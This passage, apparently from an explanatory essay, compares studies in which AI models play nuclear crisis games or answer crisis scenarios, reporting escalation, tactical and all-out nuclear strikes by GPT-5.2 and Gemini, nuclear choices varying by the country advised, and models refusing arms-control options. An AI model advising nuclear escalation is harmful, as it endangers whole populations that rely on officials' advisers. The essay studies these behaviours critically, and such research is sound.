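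Payne also found that restraint could encourage an opponent. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually kept its word and held back, and it lost every game against the other models because they learned that they could safely go further. In Bateson's terms, its opponents responded to weakness, as complementary rivals do. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won three-quarters and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. Game theory predicts such a change when both sides know which turn is the last. But the deadlines came with different stories about the crisis, so Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, and Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline.

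All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to Payne's main text, a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices to that level. Some of his footnotes, however, describe those choices as deliberate.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models for single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and each model answered every version of them five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but chose an actual strike in less than 2 per cent. The two models that chose nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and so is ERNIE, which chose them least. The country that a model was advising made a larger difference. The models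 chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. A model gave the same answer to a question all five times in only 43 per cent of cases.

Payne's 95 per cent is higher partly because it counts games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of the games would include one. The rest of the difference may come from his rules, his choice of models or the players' reactions to each other. Jensen and colleagues could not observe such reactions, because no other player responded to the model's decision.

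None of the three experiments is good evidence about how governments behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The models were also trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, so they may repeat what strategists wrote about escalation rather than what leaders did. The results matter more directly if officials use such models as advisers. Bateson warned of something close to this in 1966, when he said that computers would confirm the rules that governments gave them.

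Jensen and colleagues gave AI models arms-control scenarios in which the models could only cooperate or refuse, and most models refused at least half the time. The researchers then repeated a few of the questions, letting the models answer "None of the above" and asking for an alternative. The models chose this option in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.
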